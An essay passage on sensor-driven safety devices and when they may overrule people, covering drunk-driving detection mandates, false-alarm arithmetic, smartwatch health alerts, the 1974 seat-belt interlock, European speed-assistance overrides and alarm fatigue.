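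Fix (2026) reports in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had still issued no rule by late October. Politics is only part of the reason. In a February report to Congress, quoted by the Reason Foundation, NHTSA said that current systems hadn't shown the precision, speed and reliability the law demands. According to Fix, NHTSA also warned that a system that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong millions of times a year. On 3 December, President Trump marked National Impaired Driving Prevention Month by calling for enforcement against impaired drivers, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026).

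### What refusing to sense would cost

The obvious objection to the fourth position is that people die when devices don't monitor them. MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the HALT Act will save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully implemented. That is about 84% of the 11,904 drunk-driving deaths in 2024. Preventing that many would require a system that works almost perfectly in almost every car, and no such system exists. But even a tenth of that benefit would save about a thousand lives a year.

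The Reason Foundation would prefer to enforce the ignition interlock orders that many convicted drivers ignore, at a cost of less than $4 a day per car. Enforcing them is sensible, but it would miss most of the problem, since only 6% of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes had a recent conviction.

Many lifesaving devices don't need to monitor the user. A smoke alarm samples the air, and automatic emergency braking reacts to a car or pedestrian ahead, whoever is driving. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA requires this braking in new cars from September 2029, but proposed in November to allow two more years. A road-safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Someone who wants devices to leave welfare alone could consistently agree with that group if their objection is to devices that build up a picture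 of a person.

Some dangers show only in the person, such as a driver's closing eyes. For those, a maker can process the data on the device, as Tesla does with its cabin camera unless the owner turns on sharing. An insurer can't buy a recording that never leaves the car. Local processing also cuts off two of the three directions in Yeung's loop, the reports to the designer and the lessons from other people. The first remains, because a fridge can learn one person's weaknesses without sending data anywhere. Local processing also doesn't prevent domination if the maker can reverse the arrangement with an update.

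Another reply is that some people want these functions. The patients who helped write their own insulin software asked for more automation, and someone with epilepsy who lives alone may badly want a watch that calls for help. Yeung compares people's acceptance of data-driven services to the consent of a compulsive gambler. The comparison may be fair for a feed designed to hold people's attention, but it is a poor description of a fall alarm that goes off once in five years.

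Supporters of the fourth position can answer that such people should buy a separate device made for the purpose. This protects everybody else from functions they never wanted, but help then reaches only those who know they need it and can pay for it, which leaves out many people who will fall.

### Which interventions the arguments reach

The three arguments bear on different features of a device, so their force varies with the intervention.

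| Intervention | Hypernudging | Domination | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat cut-off built into a stove's hardware | No | No | No |
| Automatic emergency braking | No | Only through updates | Slight |
| Drowsiness chime, with images kept in the car | No, if the rule is the same for everyone | Only through updates | Slight |
| Watch that calls an ambulance after a fall | No | Slight, if the wearer can cancel and switch it off | Some, if insurers can get the record |
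| Car that refuses to start | No, because it removes the option | Strong, if the driver can't contest the reading | Some, if the readings leave the car |
| Personalised diet prompts on a fridge that carries advertising | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The diet prompts are the hardest to defend, although they force nobody to do anything and a wrong one does little damage. They would be the first to be approved if force were the only test. There is also the least need for them, because a person deciding what to eat is awake, in no immediate danger and able to ask for advice. The ambulance call is far more drastic, but it is rare, the wearer can anticipate it, and it follows the same published sequence for everyone.

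## How often the sensors are right

Sensor accuracy matters a great deal to three of the four positions, but the case for leaving welfare alone doesn't depend on it. An owner asked to permit automatic calls for help needs to know how many of the calls will be mistakes. A device that weighs benefit against harm needs a good estimate of how likely it is that something is wrong. Letting a device overrule a person is hard to justify if it is usually mistaken about them.

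Engineers measure a detector's accuracy with two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases it catches. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alarm. A detector with 95% specificity therefore raises a *false alarm* in 5% of harmless cases.

The chance that a given alarm is correct depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is among the cases the device examines. Suppose a watch with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 10,000 hard jolts, and the wearer has fallen in 100 of them (these numbers are invented).

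| | Real falls | Other jolts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Silence | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. The watch makes a mistake on just one harmless jolt in 20, but there are 99 times as many harmless jolts as falls. If frail people wore the same watch and 1,000 of the 10,000 jolts were falls, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so 67% would be correct. In general:

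Share of alarms that are correct = (*Se* × *r*) / (*Se* × *r* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *r*))

Here *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *r* is the base rate. When *r* is tiny, false alarms (the second term in the denominator) far outnumber true ones unless *Sp* is extremely close to 1.

A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. In the first example, a watch that never raised an alarm would be useless, but it would still classify 99% of the jolts correctly.

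### The American rule on impaired drivers

The largest real case is Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law, which mandates cars that detect drunk drivers. A car may monitor the driver's performance to identify whether they may be impaired, detect whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08%, or do both. With any of these designs, the car must be able to prevent or limit driving when it detects a problem, and it must detect the problem "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action from the people in the car.

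NHTSA missed the law's deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which would move the deadline to 15 November 2027, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. The agency's only formal step so far is a January 2024 notice asking the public for information.

NHTSA has to report to Congress every year until it issues the rule, and in February 2026 it said it was still committed to issuing it. Since 2008, it has helped develop two alcohol sensors, one that samples the driver's breath and one that shines light into the skin. In December 2024, NHTSA expected the breath sensor to be available for licensing by the end of 2025, and expected that building it into cars would take another 18 to 24 months. By February 2026, neither sensor was ready for cars sold to the public.

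Most driver-monitoring cameras look for drowsiness, distraction or sudden illness. NHTSA says it is difficult to tell alcohol impairment from drowsiness. Confusing the two matters because an alert that may help a tired driver pay attention again won't make a drunk driver sober.

An NHTSA-published review of 331 technologies found no product on sale that could identify alcohol impairment during driving. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the technology "already exists today", which is true of prototypes. Consumer Reports also notes that some suppliers say their cameras can detect intoxication and will appear in several Japanese makers' models. The law requires a system that works "accurately" but gives no figure for accuracy, and NHTSA hasn't settled on one.

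### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

The closest NHTSA has come to giving an accuracy figure is the 99.9% in its February report. The agency estimated that this accuracy would still produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, and said it knew of no technology that claimed to come anywhere close to it.

According to the report, Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, about 127 million of them with a driver impaired by alcohol. Suppose that every car has the system, that it checks the driver once per trip, and that its sensitivity and specificity are both 99.9%.

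| | Impaired trips | Sober trips |
|---|---|---|
| Car blocks the trip | about 127 million | about 227 million |
| Car allows the trip | about 127,000 | about 226.6 billion |

The cars would block about 354 million trips, about 36% of them correctly. Never blocking anyone would be correct for about 99.94% of trips, which is better than the sensors' 99.9%.

The estimate of 227 million wrongful blocks is well above NHTSA's own range, and the agency doesn't explain how it calculated that range. It may have been considering the early years, when only new cars would have the system. If equipped cars made a tenth of all trips, the system would wrongly block about 23 million trips a year.

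AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey 2022*, the source of the 227 billion, found that the average driver makes 2.44 trips a day, or about 890 a year. At one error per thousand trips, the car would wrongly keep a driver who never drinks from driving nearly once a year, on average. But if something about a person's face, breath or medical condition causes repeated sensor errors, that person might be stuck every week while most drivers never have a problem.

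The number of impaired trips is much less certain than the total number of trips. The CDC, the American public-health agency, estimated impaired trips by asking people how often in the past 30 days they had driven after "perhaps too much to drink" and multiplying the answers by 12. The CDC now puts the 2020 total at 125 million, which makes almost no difference. People may forget such trips or not admit to them, and someone who feels they have had too much may still be under the limit.

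Breath tests at the roadside suggest a higher base rate. In a survey that NHTSA ran in 2013 and 2014, about 1.5% of drivers on weekend nights were at or above the legal limit. On weekdays during the day it was 0.4%, according to *National Roadside Survey results show drunk driving at lowest rate ever*. The self-reports imply that only 0.056% of trips involve impairment, about a seventh of even the weekday rate. With the same 99.9% system, the results would be:

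| Source of the base rate | Impaired share | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports, all trips | 0.056% | 36% |
| Roadside tests, weekday daytime | 0.4% | 80% |
| Roadside tests, weekend nights | 1.5% | 94% |

The survey is over a decade old and covered only certain times of the week, so it can't replace the national estimate. But it suggests that 36% is too pessimistic, perhaps by a lot. The number of sober people whose cars won't move stays about the same, because nearly all trips are sober on any of these figures.

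In the roadside survey, 8.3% of drivers on weekend nights had some alcohol in their systems, and more than four times as many had been drinking legally as were over the limit. Mistakes are likely among these legal drinkers. NHTSA says error rates around the limit are still unacceptably high. The agency counts it as a false alarm if a car won't start for a driver at 0.07%, though most people would forgive that mistake more easily than blocking someone who had drunk no alcohol.

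NHTSA values the deaths in crashes related to alcohol impairment at about $165 billion for 2023. If a system like this prevented all of them, it could wrongly block 227 million trips and still do more good than harm, as long as the average wrongful block did less than about $730 of damage. If it prevented half, the limit would be about $365. Counting injuries would raise both limits. The calculation doesn't depend on the disputed number of impaired trips.

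Most wrongful blocks would mean a taxi fare or a late arrival, so on expected benefit alone, the case for a system with 99.9% specificity looks fairly strong. But some would be terrible, such as one that stops a parent from driving a choking child to hospital. Someone who thinks a device needs permission would also object that the people inconvenienced have done nothing wrong. No system is close to 99.9%. At 99% specificity, the cars would wrongly block about 2.3 billion trips, and the break-even damage would fall to about $73.

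A second test would help more than small improvements to the first. Suppose a driver whose car won't start can blow into a tester that clears 99% of sober people and catches 99% of impaired ones. If the two tests make mistakes independently, wrongful blocks fall from 227 million to about 2.3 million, and about 98% of the remaining blocks are correct, even using the low base rate. The tests might not be independent, because something on the driver's breath could cause errors in both. A tester that someone has to blow into also isn't passive, although hardly anyone would need to use it. It is harder to decide what the car should do if it detects impairment while moving, because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous.

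### Heart-rhythm and blood-pressure alerts

An alert on a watch does much less to a person than a car that won't start, so it can be wrong more often and still be useful. The Apple Watch looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms. The best-known test of this feature is the Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*.

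The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 Americans with no known atrial fibrillation. The watch's optical sensor measured the gaps between heartbeats, and several irregular readings triggered a notification. The wearer could then have a video consultation and receive by post a patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity for up to a week.

Only 2,161 people, about 0.5%, got a notification. Of the 450 who returned a usable patch, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. Some of the other 66% may also have had it when they were notified, because the condition can come and go and the patch arrived days later. A fairer comparison is to count only the later notifications that people got while wearing the patch. In 84% of those cases, the patch recorded atrial fibrillation at the same moment.

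Even so, 84% is probably too high for a first notification. Everyone in that comparison had already received one, so the condition was much more common among them than among ordinary wearers. Only about a fifth of the people notified returned a usable patch. The study also couldn't measure sensitivity, because people who got no notification didn't wear patches that could show whether they had the condition.

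Since September 2025, some Apple watches have checked for signs of high blood pressure over 30-day periods. The software analyzes how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat and doesn't measure blood pressure itself. In Apple's validation study of more than 2,000 people, the feature had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%, so it missed nearly six in ten people with high blood pressure and wrongly flagged about 8% of those without it.

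The detector may still help, depending on what people would have done without it. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and many people don't know they have it. Suppose 15% of a group of younger wearers and 45% of a group of older ones have it without knowing. Apart from these assumed base rates, the calculation uses only Apple's two rates.

| Per 1,000 wearers | Younger group | Older group |
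|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 62 | 185 |
| False alerts | 65 | 42 |
| Cases missed | 88 | 265 |
| Chance of high blood pressure after an alert | 49% | 81% |
| Chance of high blood pressure with no alert | 10% | 34% |

In the older group, 185 people get a correct alert and 42 get a false one. Apple tells anyone who gets an alert to measure their blood pressure with an ordinary arm cuff for a week. A false alert therefore causes a week of mild inconvenience and some worry, while a correct one may lead to treatment that prevents a stroke.

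The danger comes from the missed cases. If an older wearer gets no alert, the chance that she has high blood pressure falls only from 45% to 34%. If she assumes her blood pressure is fine and skips a check she would otherwise have had, the watch has made her worse off. Because the detector misses so many cases, it wouldn't take many people doing this to cancel much of the benefit. A maker can reduce the risk by never showing a green tick or the word "normal", and by stating on the setup screen that the feature misses more than half of cases.

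Drivers could make the same mistake. NHTSA worries that people with distraction alerts could come to think that looking away from the road is fine as long as they look back before the alert sounds. Similarly, a tired driver who hears no drowsiness chime may decide she is fit to carry on, although the silence means only that the camera hasn't detected signs of drowsiness.

### Stress, mood and eating

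A blood test can show whether a driver was over the limit, and an arm cuff can check a watch's estimate of blood pressure. No such test exists for stress or sadness. Readings are usually compared with what people report about themselves, and people can be unsure or wrong. A maker that advertises "90% accurate stress detection" should have to explain what it compared the readings with.

The signals are also ambiguous. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, point out that a raised heart rate could come from exercise, coffee or a difficult meeting. They also argue that people see sensor data as objective, so a guess phrased as "you are stressed" carries more authority than it deserves. Such an alert might worry someone enough to raise their heart rate, which the device would then treat as confirmation. The paper makes a design argument and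 reports no measurements, but measurements elsewhere give reason to take it seriously.

In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) compared data from Garmin watches with students' own reports. Nearly 800 students wore the watches for about three months and answered questions on their phones several times a day. The watches did better on sleep than on stress. For most students, the watch's stress score had little or no relation to how stressed they said they felt. This may be partly because the score measures bodily arousal, which also rises when someone is excited or running for a bus. That makes it a poor basis for deciding that someone needs help.

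Facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that people don't move their faces in the same way each time they feel a given emotion. Someone may scowl because they are concentrating, and an angry person may not scowl at all. A cabin camera can measure how long a driver's eyes stay closed, which is fairly direct evidence of sleepiness, but the same images are much weaker evidence that the driver is angry.

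The errors also affect some people more than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition programs. One rated Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling just as much. Newer programs may do better, but anyone selling a device that reads faces should test for this.

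Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with phone data in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools that predict depression risk using smartphone sensed-behavioral data*. Their software underestimated the risk for some groups, ranking people with depression below healthier people from other groups. The behaviour associated with depression differed between groups, so a useful warning sign in one group could be misleading in another. A single average accuracy figure would not show these differences. The problem would be worse where depression is rare, because a larger share of the warnings would be false.

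Devices can detect eating rather well because it involves a distinctive movement. Morshed, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Real-Time Eating Detection System for Capturing Eating Moments and Triggering Ecological Momentary Assessments*. They had 28 students wear smartwatches that detected repeated hand-to-mouth gestures. The system caught about 96% of meals, and about 80% of its detections were correct. It helped that students eat several times a day.

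But the movement shows only that someone is eating, not whether the meal is unhealthy or whether the person is eating out of boredom. A device would need to know both before it gave advice. Morshed and colleagues sensibly handled this by sending the student a few questions about the meal each time eating was detected. A fridge has less information, because it doesn't even detect the eating.

### How much accuracy an action needs

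Under Horvitz's threshold for acting, at least *C* / (*C* + *B*) of alarms must be correct, where *C* is the harm of acting on a false alarm and *B* is the gain from acting on a correct one. The table below uses invented values for both, and assumes that the condition is present in 1 in 1,000 checks and that the detector catches 90% of real cases.

| Action | Gain if right, compared with harm if wrong | Share of alarms that must be correct | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
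|---|---|---|---|
| Sound a chime | 19 times as large | 5% | 1 in 58 |
| Message a relative | 4 times as large | 20% | 1 in 277 |
| Cut a stove's power, with a button to restore it | Equal | 50% | 1 in 1,110 |
| Lock a door, with no way to object | One-ninth as large | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |

The chime can be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still be worthwhile, at least until people tire of it and switch it off. The locked door needs a false-alarm rate about 170 times lower than the chime's. If the condition were ten times rarer, every rate in the last column would have to be about ten times lower.

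Stronger actions don't always need better evidence, because they may also do more good. Phoning an ambulance is drastic, but if the wearer is unconscious, the benefit may be hundreds of times greater than the harm of a wasted journey. The share of alarms that must be real to justify the call would then be below 1%. An Apple Watch also checks that the wearer is still before it phones for help, which raises the share of calls that are for real emergencies.

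A designer can't fill in the last column for stress and mood, because without an agreed test there is no trustworthy false-alarm rate. A watch whose readings suggest stress can reasonably offer its wearer a breathing exercise that she can ignore, but it shouldn't message her sister.

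## Whether people can stop or undo the device

Thaler and Sunstein's defence of defaults relies on people being able to opt out easily. Those who would protect people from their own choices worry that someone drunk, tired or confused will opt out at the wrong moment. Who is right depends on how the five kinds of override work in practice.

| Kind of override | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
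| Veto window before the action | Cancelling the Apple Watch's countdown | No use to someone unconscious, and too slow for some dangers |
| Overriding one action as it happens | Pressing the accelerator past a speed limiter | Can happen by accident |
| Reversing the action afterwards | Turning a stove ring back on | Some effects are permanent |
| Lasting off switch | Disabling fall detection in the settings | People may forget that it is off |
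| Off setting that resets itself | Silencing speed warnings for one journey | People with a settled view have to repeat the choice |

People can easily undo a device's changes to physical settings, but they can't easily take back information it has shared. If a cooker cuts the power to a ring by mistake, the cook can restore it within seconds, which keeps the harm of a false alarm small. If a watch sends a man's daughter an alert that he fell, she will still know about it after he cancels the alert.

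### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The United States once required a safety device with no off switch. From January 1972, most new American cars had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear without wearing a seat belt. Drivers got around it by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so that it couldn't retract. NHTSA responded by requiring an ignition interlock on all 1974 models, starting on 15 August 1973.

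According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the driver was seated and had either latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. The car also checked the order of events, so a belt buckled before anyone sat down no longer counted. A similar check covered the front passenger.

The interlock roughly doubled belt use. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, against 28% in 1973 models with only the light and buzzer. A later NHTSA study in 19 cities found 67% and 28%. Still, 33% to 41% of drivers in the 1974 models were unbelted, though the interlock was supposed to prevent it. Some had disconnected it or found a way round it, and belt use fell as more people did so.

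NHTSA had some warning of this from an earlier study it had funded, which used rental cars. About a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car, and those who tried the more demanding versions were the most likely to say so.

Congress ended the seat belt interlock requirement after little more than a year. The House voted 339 to 49 against it after many angry letters, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. In the White House's *Statement by the President*, dated 28 October 1974, Gerald Ford announced that he had signed the repeal. He urged Americans to buckle up, but called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

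The new law also barred NHTSA from requiring a continuous buzzer, so the agency replaced the device that people couldn't refuse with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tried an eight-second version in rental cars at Phoenix airport, it made no measurable difference. With the reminder, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% without it.

American seat belt use eventually reached 75%, and the Transportation Research Board credits most of the later gains to state laws and police campaigns. So people accepted compulsion from a law but not from an ignition interlock. One reason may be that a law leaves room for ordinary exceptions. The interlock wouldn't let a driver idle the engine or move the car at low speed without a belt, but a police officer would probably ignore both.

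### Speed warnings that return at every start

Since July 2024, new cars sold in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, and every version must let the driver override it. The system works out the local speed limit from road signs, maps or both, then either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car back. If the system cuts engine power at the limit, the driver only has to press the accelerator further to override it, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group.

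The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets a driver switch off the whole speed assistance system, or keep the speed limit display and switch off only the warning or the speed control. The maker may add a button that mutes a single warning. While the system is fully off, a light on the dashboard stays on. The whole system turns back on at the next start, though the maker may have this happen only if the driver's door has been opened.

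The regulation's preamble gives no reason for the reset, but two plausible ones are that the next driver may not be the person who switched the system off, and that speeding endangers people outside the car. The EU's rules for drowsiness warnings, in a text published by the Austrian Parliament, include the same kind of reset, and both reasons apply there too. Neither reason would justify a fridge turning its diet prompts back on every morning after someone had switched them off.

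Turning speed assistance back on must not take more actions than turning it off, but the rules on the driver's controls don't limit how many actions turning it off can take. The GDPR, by contrast, requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A maker could follow the speed rules and still put the switch under several menus, which a driver would have to go through on every trip to turn the system off.

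The British consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and found that 46% of those with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time. Most of them said they didn't need it. Some had better reasons, such as a woman whose car showed a limit of 80 in a 30 mph zone. In tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, one model showed the wrong limit a quarter of the time, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Awan (2026) reports that Thatcham's road tests also exposed gaps in how regulators assess these systems before approving them.

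"At least some of the time" covers both a driver who silenced the car once in a village with bad signs and one who does it every morning. The regulation should produce better figures, because carmakers had to report how long drivers kept each type of system on and how often they overrode the limit. National authorities then had to send combined totals to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024. These reports can't identify individual drivers, and the car may not keep a running record of speeding incidents. So drivers have less reason than GM's customers had to fear that a safety feature will raise their insurance premiums.

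### What people switch off, and alarm fatigue

People switch off some systems far more than others. The device in *Buckling Up* interrupted every journey, whereas emergency braking rarely activates and most drivers leave it on. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) cites a check of cars brought in for service at 14 dealerships around Washington, D.C. Emergency braking was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane departure prevention, which steers the car back when it drifts, was on in only 8%. In about 2,000 General Motors cars, forward collision warnings were on for 91% of driving time and lane departure warnings for about 50%.

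In the British survey, by Which?, 34% of drivers said they switched off emergency braking and 32% said they switched off drowsiness monitoring. These figures look less reassuring than those from the dealership check, but the check recorded each car's setting at one moment, while Which? asked whether people ever switched a feature off. The cars, countries and years also differ. In both studies, drivers switched off lane keeping much more often than emergency braking. Half of those who switched off lane keeping told Which? that it was dangerous, annoying or distracting.

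Many professional drivers also turn off lane keeping. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 56% said they did, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is much more popular. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) reports that only 12.8% of car drivers in a European survey actively switched it off. This is partly because drivers choose when to use it, so it rarely surprises them.

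*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alarms after hearing too many that didn't matter. The term comes from hospitals, where monitors can sound so often that staff start to miss or silence them. According to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*, drivers complain of false alarms and constant beeping, and some switch a system off for good after one bad experience.

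This changes the arithmetic of false alarms. Suppose that a share *p* of a device's alarms are correct, and that each false alarm has a chance *q* of making the owner switch it off permanently. Then:

Chance that the device is still on for its first real alarm = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The chime can be worthwhile even if 19 out of 20 of its alarms are false, which makes *p*, the share of alarms that are right, 0.05. If each false alarm has a 1 in 100 chance of making an owner turn it off, 84% of owners will still have it on when the first correct alarm comes. If the chance is 1 in 20, only 51% will. With the same 1 in 20 chance, a detector whose alarms are right half the time would still be on for 95% of owners.

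Horvitz's threshold treats each alarm separately, so it leaves out the later alarms that an irritated owner will miss after switching the device off. A maker should count that lost protection as part of the harm of a false alarm, so even a harmless chime needs to be right more often than the formula suggests. An off setting that resets after each journey limits the loss to that journey. But if the resetting is annoying enough, people will look for a permanent way round it, as they did in 1973 by knotting their seat belts.

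### Overrides that the maker can take away

The Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, was too easy to silence. Its owner could temporarily silence some alerts by waving an arm near the unit, which was useful when burnt toast set off an alarm on a ceiling out of reach. But people also move their arms a lot during a fire, and CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), a notice from the American product-safety regulator, warned that activity near the unit during a fire could delay the alarm.

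The recall of 21 May 2014 covered about 440,000 alarms, all shipped with the wave feature on. Nest had received no reports of injuries or damage. It fixed the problem with an automatic update that disabled the feature, and told owners who had never connected their alarms to the internet to connect them.

The gesture was the wrong signal because people are more likely to make it in a real emergency. A good override needs an action that people rarely perform by accident, especially during the event the device exists to detect. Removing the gesture was sensible, but it also shows how much control a maker keeps. Nest removed this way of silencing the alarm from hundreds of thousands of devices without asking anyone, and could have removed a more important one just as easily.

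Many electricity companies pay customers to let them adjust thermostats remotely to reduce air conditioning when demand is high. Xcel Energy in Colorado, for example, offered $100 for joining and $25 a year. Customers could normally cancel an adjustment if the house got too warm. But on 30 August 2022, during what the company called an energy emergency, about 22,000 customers couldn't change the temperature for several hours.

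People who voluntarily join a scheme that adjusts their appliances have, by some standards, consented to the adjustments. But they have agreed to much more if they can't cancel an adjustment than if they can. A permission record should therefore state whether anyone can suspend the user's ability to cancel, and for how long. The number of people who cancel is a poor measure of consent, because a household that doesn't cancel may be comfortable, or out, or unable to find the button.

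### Emergency braking, where a veto comes too late

Automatic emergency braking leaves no time to ask the driver, and a driver who could judge the danger and respond in time wouldn't need the car to brake for her. The American standard covers cars closing on a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph. At that speed, a car would travel about 40 metres during a one-second veto window and 1.2 kilometres during a 30-second countdown like the Apple Watch's.

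Drivers can't veto or undo a stop made by automatic emergency braking, so they have to choose in advance whether to leave the system on or switch it off. Mill's argument for holding someone back from an unsafe bridge applies here too, since hardly anyone wants to hit the car in front. In 2024 NHTSA expected its standard for these systems to save at least 360 lives a year. But one Which? reviewer had cars brake for crossroads that didn't exist, and nearly all of the protection against such false stops has to come from the accuracy of the sensors.

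Accuracy is also the official reason for the delay NHTSA proposed in late November 2026. Perez reports that the agency's administrator said the technology hadn't progressed as much as expected, and that extra time would make the systems reliable and trusted. Carmakers had trouble in tests of 2025 models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規* (林, 2026). The standard requires braking at high speed and in the dark.

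The two-year delay in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* is still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment, although the headline makes it sound final. Until NHTSA adopts it, the deadline remains 1 September 2029, the date in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The proposal would move that deadline to 1 September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from September 2030 to September 2032.

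### What an override tells the device

A person may cancel an action because the device misread the situation, because they understood the danger and chose differently, or because they pressed the wrong button. The device receives the same input in each case.

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports on seventeen Porsche employees who commuted for a week in cars that set their own speed. Each time the drivers stepped in, they recorded a voice note giving their reason. They stepped in 3,335 times in about 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

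| Reason for stepping in | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| A situation the system wasn't built for, such as a red light | 27.7% |
| Wrong information from the map or sensors | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Other or unknown | 3.7% |

(The shares give each driver equal weight, and don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

A car that treated every override as a sensor error would have been wrong in about seven out of eight cases. Treating every override as a preference worth learning would also have been risky, because roughly a fifth of them were drivers exceeding the speed limit on a straight road. The sample is small, and all of the drivers already knew the system well, so the proportions would differ for a stove or a watch. But few products record why people override them, and without those reasons a maker can only guess at the proportions.

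Drivers who intervened more often in tasks the system was designed to handle were less satisfied with it. Interventions in tasks it wasn't designed for, such as braking for a red light, had no clear effect on satisfaction. People seem to forgive a device more readily for not doing something than for doing it in a way they dislike.

The same ambiguity arose in *AROMA* (Ning, Seo and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system that helps blind and low-vision people follow video recipes. A phone strapped to the cook's chest films the counter. Every two seconds, software compares the footage with the recipe, and it speaks up if the cook seems to have missed a step or done one wrongly.

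Eight people tried the system, without heat or sharp knives. Participants welcomed some corrections, such as when it stopped a cook from adding miso paste before the tofu. But they were annoyed when it corrected things they had done on purpose. One found a cutting step difficult and skipped it, and the system kept prompting her to finish it because it couldn't tell from the camera whether she had skipped the step deliberately or forgotten it.

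The cooks could at least talk to this assistant, which they couldn't do with an ordinary stove. They also found unwanted prompts easy to ignore, so a wrong one did little damage. Ning and colleagues suggest letting people set how readily the system prompts them, and having it model what the cook intends so that it can tell a mistake from a deliberate change. Letting people adjust the prompts seems safer, because the system can also be wrong about what the cook intends.

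### What an override needs

An override has to work for a person in the state that the device is responding to. A tired cook with oily hands can press a large button on the stove, but she may not manage to find her phone, unlock it and open an app. The button should also take slightly more effort than an accidental press. Requiring a two-second hold would be enough, and would have prevented people from silencing the Nest smoke alarm with an accidental wave.

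People need options short of permanently turning off a device's warnings, because otherwise someone annoyed by one mistake will turn them all off. Jung and colleagues suggest that people should be able to defer or modify an action as well as reject it. On a stove, that might mean "ask me again in ten minutes" or "lower the heat instead".

Overriding a device briefly, without switching it off, shouldn't bring a penalty. Some Tesla owners interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said the car locked them out of its driver assistance if they went too fast while it was on. The lockout may deter some speeding, but one owner had learned to switch the assistance off before speeding past other cars and then switch it on again.

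Switching a device off can also leave a person in the middle of a task it was handling. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of real drivers taking back control from driver assistance. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the one ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of those, the time to a potential collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after they took over.

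The drivers may still have been right to step in, since braking takes time to work and nobody knows what the system would have done if they had left it on. But what happened suggests that an override should stop only what the person wants stopped. A driver who cancels cruise control still needs emergency braking, and a cook who turns a ring back on still needs the smoke alarm.

The device should also show when it is off, as European cars must, because the next person to use it may assume it is monitoring. The stove in Maria's permission record meets several of these conditions, since its switch is on the front panel and works during the alarm. It would be better with a light that stays on after she withdraws permission.

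A designer may limit an override in a few cases. Emergency braking leaves no time for a veto. When the main danger is to other people, a regulator can justify cancelling the driver's override each time the car starts or, for a convicted drunk driver, a lock that he can't cancel. Someone may ask in advance for a delay, like the man who wants his stove to make him wait a minute after midnight. If the oil is already smoking, the stove can reasonably require a longer press before it restores the heat.

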